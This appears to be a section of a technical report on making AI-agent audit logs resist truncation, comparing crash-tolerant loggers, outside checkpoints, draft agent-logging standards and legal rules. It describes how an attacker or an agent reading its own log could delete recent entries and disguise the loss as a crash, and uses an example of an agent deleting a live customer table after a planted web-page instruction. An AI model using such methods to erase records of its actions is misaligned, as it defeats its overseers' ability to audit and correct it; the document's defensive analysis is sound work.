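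The rating for transparency logs seems too low. Under that rating, the verifier has to trust the log's operator, which is right for a log without witnesses. If a log requires cosignatures from four of its five witnesses, a dishonest operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses to maintain a split view.

The claim that the parties need no prior agreement is also too strong. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that a verifier needs the log's contract and sender address, for example from a statement the operator has signed. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could run two loggers with different addresses and anchor a separate history for each. In their test of forked logs, the verifier compared the false branch with the original's anchors, so it already had the right address. If one address submits two anchors for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the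 later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

Blockchains have outages too. The cheaper layer-2 chains often depend on a single sequencer, the service that orders transactions. If the sequencer stops or rejects an anchor, the logger may be able to submit the anchor through the main chain instead. The agent's newest entries aren't covered until the anchor is recorded.

The blockchain holds only hashes, so the parties also need a separate arrangement for keeping the entries and disclosing them.

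Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. They reserve the blockchain for parties who haven't agreed on anyone neutral. Timestamping detects truncation only if the auditor keeps the tokens. Companies that connect their agents under a contract can name a checkpoint holder in it, so most of them probably don't need a blockchain.

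## How can a verifier tell an attack from a crash or a lawful deletion?

A log that is shorter than its checkpoint has lost entries. An attacker may have deleted them, but a power failure can also destroy the newest entries, and an operator may have deleted some to comply with a retention rule. An attacker can use either explanation as cover, for example by deleting e7 and e8 and then cutting the power.

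### How a power failure shortens a log

When a logger writes an entry, the operating system usually holds it in memory and sends it to the disk later. The disk may also have temporary memory. A power failure erases both, so the log on disk can end several entries before the last one the logger wrote. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) assumes that data can wait in memory for 30 seconds. The busy agent in Sharif's estimate would write three or four entries in that time, so a power failure just after e8 could remove everything from e5 onwards.

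A crash can also leave part of an entry. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on crash recovery notes that hardware often writes a single disk sector completely or not at all, but the disk may miss some writes. The entries in Sharif's estimate take one to two kilobytes each, and a traditional sector holds 512 bytes, so a power failure can easily save the start of an entry without its end.

To prevent these losses, the logger can flush each entry, which means telling the operating system to write it to disk and waiting until the disk reports success. If the agent acts only after the flush, a later power failure can't remove the record of the action unless the disk reported success too early or was damaged.

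The logger also has to flush its entries to disk before it sends a checkpoint. Suppose it sends the six-entry checkpoint while e5 and e6 are still in memory, and then the power fails. The log now has only four entries, though nobody has tampered with it. If the logger always flushes first, an ordinary power failure can't leave the log shorter than its checkpoint, so a verifier who finds a shorter log can rule out that cause.

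After a crash, a recovery routine repairs the file. *Lecture 10*, from the German software research institute MPI-SWS, describes the general approach as completing or rolling back the interrupted operation, and assumes "no malice". For a log, this usually means cutting off a damaged last entry, which is a legitimate truncation. But if the routine deletes everything from the first damaged entry onward, an attacker can change one byte of e5 to make it delete e5 to e8. A safer routine removes only an incomplete entry at the end, keeps the removed bytes in another file and logs the repair. If it finds damage anywhere else, it stops and raises an alarm.

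### The crash attack

*PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that relays security alerts from a computer to a central analysis system. The tool protects alerts from tampering while they wait in a buffer, even if an attacker has taken over the machine, and it can also hide whether the machine has raised an alert at all. The paper reports minimal overhead, based partly on data from a large enterprise. But protection from tampering doesn't preserve the buffer through a power failure, so a crash could explain the loss of any alert that had reached neither the disk nor the analysis system.

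Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, showed that an attacker can disguise truncation as a crash in earlier forward-secure loggers. In case A, a running tag should expose the deletion of e5 to e8, because the attacker can't compute a valid tag for only the first four entries. But the attacker can also delete the tag and the current key, then crash the machine. An accidental crash can have the same effect, because the operating system may erase an old key before it has saved the new one. A verifier who rejects every log without a key will therefore sometimes accuse an honest operator.

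The number of missing entries that a crash can explain depends on *B*, the largest number of entries that the buffers can hold. The verifier sees a log of *n* entries but doesn't know how long it was before the crash. Up to *B* later entries may never have reached the disk, or the crash may have damaged some of the last *B* that did. The verifier therefore has to excuse losses anywhere in a range of 2*B* positions. Avizheh and colleagues measured a maximum of 500 events per second on their computer, which gives a *B* of 15,000 over 30 seconds. For the busy agent, *B* is about four, so the range is about eight positions, the length of the entire example log.

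### Hiding the position of each entry

Blass and Noubir's design, SLiC, hides where each entry is in the file. The logger starts with a file of dummy entries and does the following for each event:

1. It encrypts the event and computes a MAC.
2. It uses a secret seed to choose a pseudo-random position in the file.
3. It moves the entry at that position to the end of the file and puts the new entry in its place.
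4. It replaces the key and the seed, and erases the old ones.

The verifier has the original key and seed, so it can work out where every entry should be. A power failure loses the most recent events, whereas an attacker who can't tell the entries apart deletes random ones. If an earlier entry, e2, is missing and a later one, e8, is still there, the verifier can usually rule out an ordinary crash.

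SLiC needs two disk writes for each event, and anyone who wants to search the log has to decrypt all of it and put it back in order. Blass and Noubir found that logging with SLiC took about 20 times as long as plain logging. Avizheh and colleagues wrote their own version and measured a factor of 47. The difference may be due to hardware or to how the keys were generated.

*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) proposes a log encoding that combines forward security with recovery of data lost in a crash. A patent application by Blass and Noubir describes storing each encrypted message in several pseudo-random places.

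SLiC assumes that the attacker sees the file only once, at the break-in. An agent with permission to read its own log could copy the file after every entry. Avizheh and colleagues show that such an attacker can truncate the log without decrypting anything. The copy from just after e4 is a valid SLiC file, so the attacker restores it after e8, deletes the keys and crashes the machine. The verifier finds a consistent four-entry log with no keys, just as after a real crash. Avizheh and colleagues conclude that no logger can detect this attack by itself if the verifier can't rely on any key surviving a crash.

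### A key that rarely changes

One solution is to keep two keys in a small protected memory that the attacker can't read before the break-in. The fast key changes with every entry, while the slow key changes at random, on average once every *g* entries. When the slow key changes, the logger uses it instead of the fast key to authenticate that entry. A crash destroys a key only if it interrupts a change, so the slow key, which changes less often, nearly always survives. The verifier computes which slow keys the machine could hold after writing a log of the given length, and rejects the log if the machine holds a different one or none.

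The log stays readable and in order. Avizheh and colleagues timed how long each logger took to write 1,048,576 events:

| Logger | Desktop computer | Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 s | 19 s |
| Two keys | 40 s | 324 s |
| SLiC | 96 s | 789 s |

On the desktop computer, the two-key logger needs about 39 microseconds per event, far less than an agent's audit trail requires.

Detection is weaker than these figures might suggest. An attacker can leave the slow key alone and hope that it also fits the shorter log. If the attacker deletes *B* + *ℓ* entries, Avizheh and colleagues give the chance of success as at most

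(1 − 1/*g*)^*ℓ* × 1/(⌊*B*/*g*⌋ + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In their test, *B* was about 15,000 and *g* was 16,384, so the second factor was 1. For smaller values of *g*, that factor relies on the attacker not knowing which of several possible keys is in the protected memory. An attacker who waits for the buffers to empty would know, so the table below leaves the factor out.

| Average entries between changes, *g* | Chance that an honest crash causes a false alarm | Value of *ℓ* at which detection is 99% likely |
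|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 1 in 100 | About 460 |
| 1,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000 | About 4,600 |
| 16,384 | Up to 1 in 16,384 | About 75,000 |

Avizheh and colleagues give a lower chance of losing keys in an honest crash, but their figure is the chance of losing both keys, and their recovery routine rejects the log if the slow key alone is missing. They suggest using several slow keys that change at different rates, which would help if the verifier tolerated the loss of one.

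With the tested settings, an attacker could delete a day of the busy agent's entries and have a better than even chance of passing. Even with *g* at 100, the slow key would have only a 4 percent chance of changing between e5 and e8. The design also fails if the attacker can take a snapshot that includes the protected memory, because the old log and the old keys match.

Avizheh and colleagues wanted to avoid depending on an outside party, and they mention that using a blockchain would require very frequent access to it. That is a serious problem for a server that logs 500 events per second, but not for an agent that logs one every nine seconds. Such an agent can flush each entry and send frequent checkpoints, so a crash can't explain the loss of any entry that a checkpoint covers.

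### Closing markers and rotated files

Many loggers also end files on purpose through rotation, which means closing the current file and starting a new one, for example every hour. An attacker could then delete the newest file or cut the end off an older one.

s4_server's *audit_log.rs*, the source code for a storage server's access log, deals with both. Its lines form a keyed chain, and when the server closes a file, it adds a closing marker:

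marker = HMACₖ(*label* ‖ *last MAC*).

The label is fixed text that prevents anyone from passing off an ordinary line's MAC as a marker. An attacker without the key can't compute a marker for a shorter file. The next file starts with a copy of the old file's last MAC, and its first entry continues the chain from there.

These features help only if the verifier requires them. By default, s4_server's verifier merely reports that a marker is missing, because files from older versions don't have one. It also checks one file at a time, so the operator has to put the files in order and confirm that each one continues from the previous one. If an attacker deletes the two newest files, every remaining file still has a valid marker, so the operator needs an outside record of the newest file to notice the loss.

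A crash also breaks the chain, because the server keeps the last MAC only in memory and starts a new, unlinked chain after a restart. An attacker who deletes recent files and restarts the server leaves the same pattern as an ordinary crash. To avoid this, a logger could read the last flushed entry when it starts, compare it with the latest outside checkpoint, and record the restart in the continued chain.

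The closing marker uses the same fixed key as the entries, so an attacker who steals the key can add a valid marker to the end of a shortened file. Ma and Tsudik's closing records avoid this problem because their logger erases its last key.

### Sessions that never close

An outside server can sign the end of a session. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, which mainly certifies research results but can also record agents. A server signs a starting record that lists the session's identity, its start time and the kinds of action the log must include. The recorder then adds a hash-chained entry before each of those actions takes effect. When the session closes, the server signs the last hash, so nobody can shorten the log afterwards without invalidating that signature.

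Until the server signs the final hash, the signed start proves only that the session existed. If someone kills the agent after e8, the server never signs h8, and an attacker can cut the chain anywhere. Closing the session doesn't help if the attacker has already shortened the log to e4, because a server that sees only hashes, and receives none before the end, would sign h4 as the final hash. Regular checkpoints during the session close most of this gap.

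The server can also set a deadline. If it has signed the start of a session but receives neither an ending nor a new checkpoint by the deadline, it can list the session as interrupted. K-Veritas already registers failed and interrupted experiment runs when they end, so that researchers can't hide unfavourable ones. But a sudden power failure may prevent the registration message from being sent, so the server still needs a deadline.

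### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Retention rules normally remove the oldest entries, whereas truncation removes the newest. If the operator deletes e1 to e3, the verifier needs a signed record that three entries are gone and that the chain continues from h3. The verifier can then start at e4 and still compare the result with h6. The count in a checkpoint must include the deleted entries, or the verifier would find three entries where it expects six and report an attack.

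Drupal's *Security model* describes how an audit module for Drupal, a content management system, lets a verifier recognize a lawful deletion. Before the module removes old rows, it can copy them to an archive file. It signs a record containing the range of rows, the number of rows, the hashes on either side of the range and the hash of the archive file. The verifier uses the hashes on either side to follow the chain across the gap.

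Sometimes an operator has to erase personal data but wants to keep the entry. The module splits each entry into a permanent part and a temporary part, which holds details such as network addresses. The chain covers only a hash of the temporary part. When the retention period ends, the module erases the data and keeps the hash, so every link still matches. It also signs a record of the range it erased, and the verifier treats an empty temporary part outside any recorded range as tampering.

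A hash doesn't always conceal the data the operator erased. If the operator erases an IPv4 address but keeps its hash, a computer can quickly hash all 4.3 billion possible addresses and find the match. The operator can prevent such guessing by hashing the data together with a long random value and later erasing both.

### Drupal's rule on deleted tails

Drupal administrators can acknowledge a break in the chain, for example after investigating a damaged row. The module records the acknowledgement as a signed event in the same chain, so nobody can change or remove it unnoticed.

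An administrator can't acknowledge a deleted tail, because an acknowledgement has to refer to rows that still exist, and the module rejects any range that extends past the current head. The warning stays until someone restores the missing rows from an archive. This rule is sensible because an administrator could otherwise complete a truncation simply by clearing the warning.

The rule relies on a signed checkpoint in the same database as the log. Drupal acknowledges that if an attacker deletes the newest rows and the checkpoints that cover them, the verifier finds nothing wrong.

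### Authorising a reset

If the missing entries cannot be recovered and the agent has to resume work, the operator needs a new starting point, but must not simply replace the old checkpoint with a lower one. nr-vault's optional strict setting follows the same principle by not recreating a missing record automatically.

A sound reset leaves the old checkpoint with its holder and adds a signed statement that includes:

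- the old checkpoint's count and head;
- the count and head of the surviving log;
- the reason for the reset, with a reference to the incident report or legal order;
- the time and the names of the people who approved it.

At least one of the people who authorise a deletion should have no control over the logger, and the signing key should be on a different machine from the logger. Otherwise, an attacker who truncated the log could also authorise the deletion.

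It is safest to start a new log under a new identity and put the hash of the reset statement in its first entry. An honest witness would refuse to cosign a shorter version of the old log anyway. The holder should link the two identities, so that a verifier who asks about the new log also learns about the old one.

### A procedure for a log that is too short

Suppose a verifier holds a checkpoint for *m* entries and receives a log with fewer. The verifier can proceed as follows:

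1. Copy the log, the disk and any keys or counters before anyone restarts the logger or runs a repair. Recovery may overwrite evidence.
2. Check the checkpoint's signature and log identity, then look for missing rotated files and archives. If they supply the missing entries and the first *m* entries reproduce the checkpoint's head, the log is complete up to *m*.
3. Ask the checkpoint holder for signed deletion or reset records. Accept one only if an authorised person signed it and it covers exactly the missing entries. A routine retention job doesn't explain why the newest entries are missing while older ones remain.
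4. Find out whether the logger flushed entries before sending checkpoints. If it did, an ordinary crash can't explain the loss. If it didn't, estimate *B* from the logging rate and the buffering time, and treat any larger loss as unexplained.
5. Look for evidence of a crash outside the machine, such as power records or the cloud provider's logs. This can confirm that a crash happened, but not that it was accidental.
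6. Compare the missing period with records from databases, gateways and other services. An action that appears there but not in the log shows what the agent did while the record is missing, whatever caused the loss.
7. Report the loss as authorised, consistent with a crash, or unexplained. Keep the checkpoint and the warning in the last two cases, even if work resumes under a new log.

In case A, the log has four entries and the checkpoint records six. If the holder has no deletion record and the logger flushed e6 before sending the checkpoint, a power failure can't explain why e5 and e6 are missing. Someone deleted them, someone restored an older copy of the disk, or the storage failed. If the logger didn't flush, this agent could easily lose two entries in a crash, and the verifier should report the cause as undetermined. The database's record that someone deleted the customer table would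 then be a strong reason to keep investigating.

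## Do logging standards and laws require protection against truncation?

Logging standards and laws mostly don't require protection against truncation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs, but not to make deletions detectable. Only one of three current proposals for agent logs requires an outside party to hold evidence that could reveal truncation.

The three proposals are Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026), and the archive format in Stone's *AIVS* (2026). SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture in which an outside service registers signed statements in an append-only log and returns signed receipts. All three are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless the author replaces them. The IETF has adopted none of them. Sharif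 lists the draft's intended status as "Standards Track", but this is only the author's aim.

| | Sharif | Emirdag | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version found | 01, August 2026 | 00, April 2026 | 01, September 2026 |
| Expires | 19 February 2027 | 15 October 2026 | 8 March 2027 |
| Signatures | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Outside checkpoint | Recommended, at the end of a session | Required, as a receipt for each record | Not required |
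| Case A under the written procedure | Accepts | Accepts, unless the verifier also asks the outside party | Accepts |
| Case B under the written procedure | Accepts | Accepts, unless the verifier also asks the outside party | Accepts |

The last two rows assume that the logger wrote all eight entries in the draft's format.

### Checks that stop at the last entry

In Sharif's format, each entry contains the SHA-256 hash of the whole previous entry, including any signature. The verifier checks the links, signatures, times, identifiers and a few other fields. Every check passes on e1 to e4 as well as on e1 to e6. The March version had five verification steps and the August version has seven, but neither new step concerns the end of the log.

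Sharif recommends ending each session with an entry that contains a "session hash", computed over all the links in order, and storing this hash in a separate append-only system. A verifier who fetched the stored hash and recomputed it from the log would detect both truncations, but the written procedure includes neither step. If the log has no signatures, an attacker can write a new closing entry with a session hash that matches the shortened log, because computing the hash requires no key.

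The rule for crashed sessions could help an attacker. If a session has no closing entry, monitoring software should add one that gives a crash as the cause. If an attacker deleted every entry after e4 and killed the agent, the monitor would add a closing entry that matches the four surviving entries, and the log would look like that of an ordinary crash. To avoid this, the monitor would have to compare the log with an outside checkpoint before closing it.

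An attacker may be able to blank out an entry instead of truncating the log. For privacy reasons, Sharif's draft lets operators replace an entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, and allows verifiers to accept the resulting mismatch. The draft doesn't require a new signature from whoever approved the deletion, so someone with write access could blank out e7 and give data protection as the reason. A reader would still see that an entry had been removed, but Drupal's signed deletion records are better evidence that somebody had the authority to remove it.

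Stone's format packs a whole session into one archive containing the log, a manifest, an optional signature and a script that the recipient can run to check them without contacting anyone. The manifest contains the number of actions and a "chain hash" computed over the hashes of all the rows, and the signature covers the chain hash. The signed chain hash reveals a cut made after signing if the verifier compares it with the log.

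The verification algorithm in the draft doesn't make that comparison. It checks the links between the rows, then separately checks the signature on the stored chain hash. Case A passes because the four remaining rows link correctly and the signature on the original eight-row chain hash is still valid. Case B passes for the same reason. Case C also passes, even if the attacker has no signing key, because nothing connects the signature to the rows. A developer could fix this by recomputing the chain hash from the rows and comparing the hash and the row count with the stored values.

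The fix would work only if the verifier required a signature and got the public key from a source other than the archive, which supplies its own key. It also wouldn't reveal truncation that happened before the export, because the manifest would describe the shortened log. Stone's claim that a valid archive proves the log is complete is therefore wrong for the newest entries.

The row hashes cover the tool's name, the time, the cost and four other fields, but not the action's inputs, outputs or errors. An attacker could change the table named in e7 from customer data to test data without changing any hash, so even an outside checkpoint wouldn't reveal the edit. Stone left these fields out so that operators could shorten outputs and redact secrets. The hashes don't cover the stored JavaScript either, which the draft nevertheless describes as "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran".

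These problems could still be fixed. W3C's Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group, which Stone co-chairs, is using version 1.0 of the format as a starting point for discussion. W3C community groups don't issue W3C standards, so this isn't a W3C endorsement.

### Registering each record with an outsider

Emirdag requires an "evidence custodian", an organization independent of the agent's operator and with no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The operator computes a chain hash for each record,

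*c*ᵢ = SHA-256(H(*record*ᵢ) ‖ *c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *time*ᵢ ‖ *agent identity*),

then signs the record and submits it. The custodian checks that the record follows the previous one, stores it and returns a signed receipt with its sequence number and chain hash. Each receipt therefore works as a checkpoint.

The draft's four-step verification algorithm compares each record only with the one before it, so by itself it accepts both truncated logs. To detect the truncation, a verifier also has to ask the custodian for its latest record. If that record is e6, the check exposes only case A, as the checkpoint in the example does. If it is e7 or e8, the check exposes both cases. Because the custodian holds the signed records and not just their hashes, investigators could also recover any missing records that the custodian had admitted.

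Records that haven't reached the custodian yet are still at risk. The operator has 300 seconds to submit a record after capturing it. At one record per second, up to about 300 records could be waiting, while the busy agent in Sharif's estimate would have about 35. Suppressing the newest records, or removing a record before it gets a number, leaves no gap in the sequence numbers, so Emirdag's argument that a gap would reveal suppressed records doesn't cover either case.

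The 300-second limit also causes trouble after an outage. If the connection fails for an hour, the custodian must reject the records from the first 55 minutes as too old. If the operator has already numbered the records, the custodian must also reject the later ones, because they no longer follow the last record it admitted. The draft has no exception for outages. The operator would have to renumber and re-sign the later records, which hides the gap, or start a new chain. A dishonest operator could use an outage as an excuse for losing inconvenient records, so the rule should let late records in and mark them as late.

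The profile also covers only "material actions", such as payments, access to regulated data and changes to outside systems that are hard to undo. Deleting the customer table in e7 clearly qualifies. Opening the web page in e5 probably doesn't, so the custodian might have a record of the deletion but not of the instruction that caused it.

In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) addresses truncation more directly, acknowledging in the abstract that a chain signed by the operator can't protect against it without help, and that registration with an outside service can. But registration is optional. Toraman also claims that the profile detects truncation "within a presented chain". This can be true only if whoever presents the chain includes a signed checkpoint covering the missing entries, and an operator who wanted to hide those entries would leave the checkpoint out.

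*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that an independent transparency service register records of consequential actions before they leave the environment where the agent runs, or as soon as the network allows. Where that service might be compromised, the paper suggests registering with several. Agents could also send their records to the agents they deal with, so that each side of a dispute would have a copy. The detailed formats are still listed as proposed work, so there is no verification procedure to test against the example.

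### CloudTrail's hourly digests

CloudTrail, which logs requests to a customer's services on Amazon's cloud platform AWS, has long used a stronger scheme than Sharif's or Stone's. It delivers log files to the customer's storage and, if the customer turns on validation, adds a digest file every hour. The digest lists the hash of each log file delivered in that hour and includes the hash and signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with a private key that the customer never has.

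If someone deletes a log file but leaves the digest that lists it, the validator reports the file as missing. But the digests are chained like log entries, so if someone deletes the newest digests along with their log files, the remaining chain is still valid.

The schedule helps in that case because CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, much like the seals for quiet periods that Dörre and Ottenhues recommended for journald. AWS's command-line validator prints both the period the user asked about and the period for which it found digests, so the user can compare them. An operator could claim that logging was off at the time, but AWS records requests to turn it off in a separate history of administrative requests, which it keeps for 90 days and customers can't delete from.

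A verifier must trust AWS to sign accurate digests and protect its keys. The customer's administrators can't forge a digest, but they can delete files unless the storage prevents it. An hour is also a long interval for an agent, since all eight entries in the example could fall within it. But the logger isn't on the agent's machine, so an intruder there would also need permission to delete from the customer's storage.

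CloudTrail records only requests to AWS, so it doesn't replace an agent's own audit trail. If the agent in the example had deleted a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database, CloudTrail's log would include the request but not the web page with the planted instruction.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

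None of these articles mentions hash chains, signatures, outside checkpoints or any other way to detect tampering. Someone who deletes last week's entries would normally breach the duty to keep them, but a provider can comply with the Act without creating any evidence that would reveal the deletion. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log anyone can shorten doesn't provide the traceability Article 12 is meant to ensure, but the text doesn't settle the question.

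The drafts make the Act sound more specific than it is. Emirdag summarizes Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging", but the article doesn't require tamper resistance. Stone claims to satisfy Article 19's content requirements, but that article covers keeping logs and sets no requirements for their content. Sharif states that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognized standards, which was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but isn't in the final Act. Sharif's compliance checklist also treats four kinds of information as general requirements, including the period of each use and the people who verified the results. The Act requires these only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd.

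Sharif also says the logging duties take effect in August 2026, but this was already out of date when the August version appeared. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

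Many agents will fall outside these duties. Cleaning up a test database isn't among the high-risk uses, so Articles 12 and 19 probably wouldn't apply to the agent in the example, even though it deleted live customer data.

More detailed requirements could come from technical standards that support the Act. Sharif claims that hash chaining meets the record-integrity requirements of prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, but doesn't quote them. If those requirements include detecting the loss of the newest entries, hash chaining alone can't meet them.

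### Rules that mention deletion

General security rules are more explicit about deletion than the AI Act is. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control, AU-9, that protects audit information from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. US federal agencies must apply it to their systems. For systems where a failure would do the most harm, the standard set of controls adds cryptographic protection and regular copying of audit information to a physically separate system.

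The organization chooses how often to copy the log, which determines how many entries it could lose. It could meet the cryptographic requirement with a hash chain that reveals edits but not truncation, so the separate copy matters more against truncation. Other options include write-once storage and requiring two people to approve a deletion. But the separate system can belong to the same organization, so AU-9 offers little protection against an operator who controls both systems.

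The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS 4.0.1, requires companies to back up audit logs promptly to a central server or to media that are difficult to alter. It also requires an alert if anyone changes existing log data. Companies that handle card payments accept these rules by contract, so the logs of an agent that processes payments may need these protections regardless of the AI Act.

Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, securities brokers must store required electronic records either in storage that prevents rewriting and erasure, or in a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion and can recreate the original record. A broker who chooses the second option has to protect the trail from truncation, because someone who deleted a record could also delete the trail's newest entry, which shows the deletion. The rule covers only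 the records that brokers must keep, such as orders and trades, so it might protect an agent's record of a trade but not the earlier steps that led to it.
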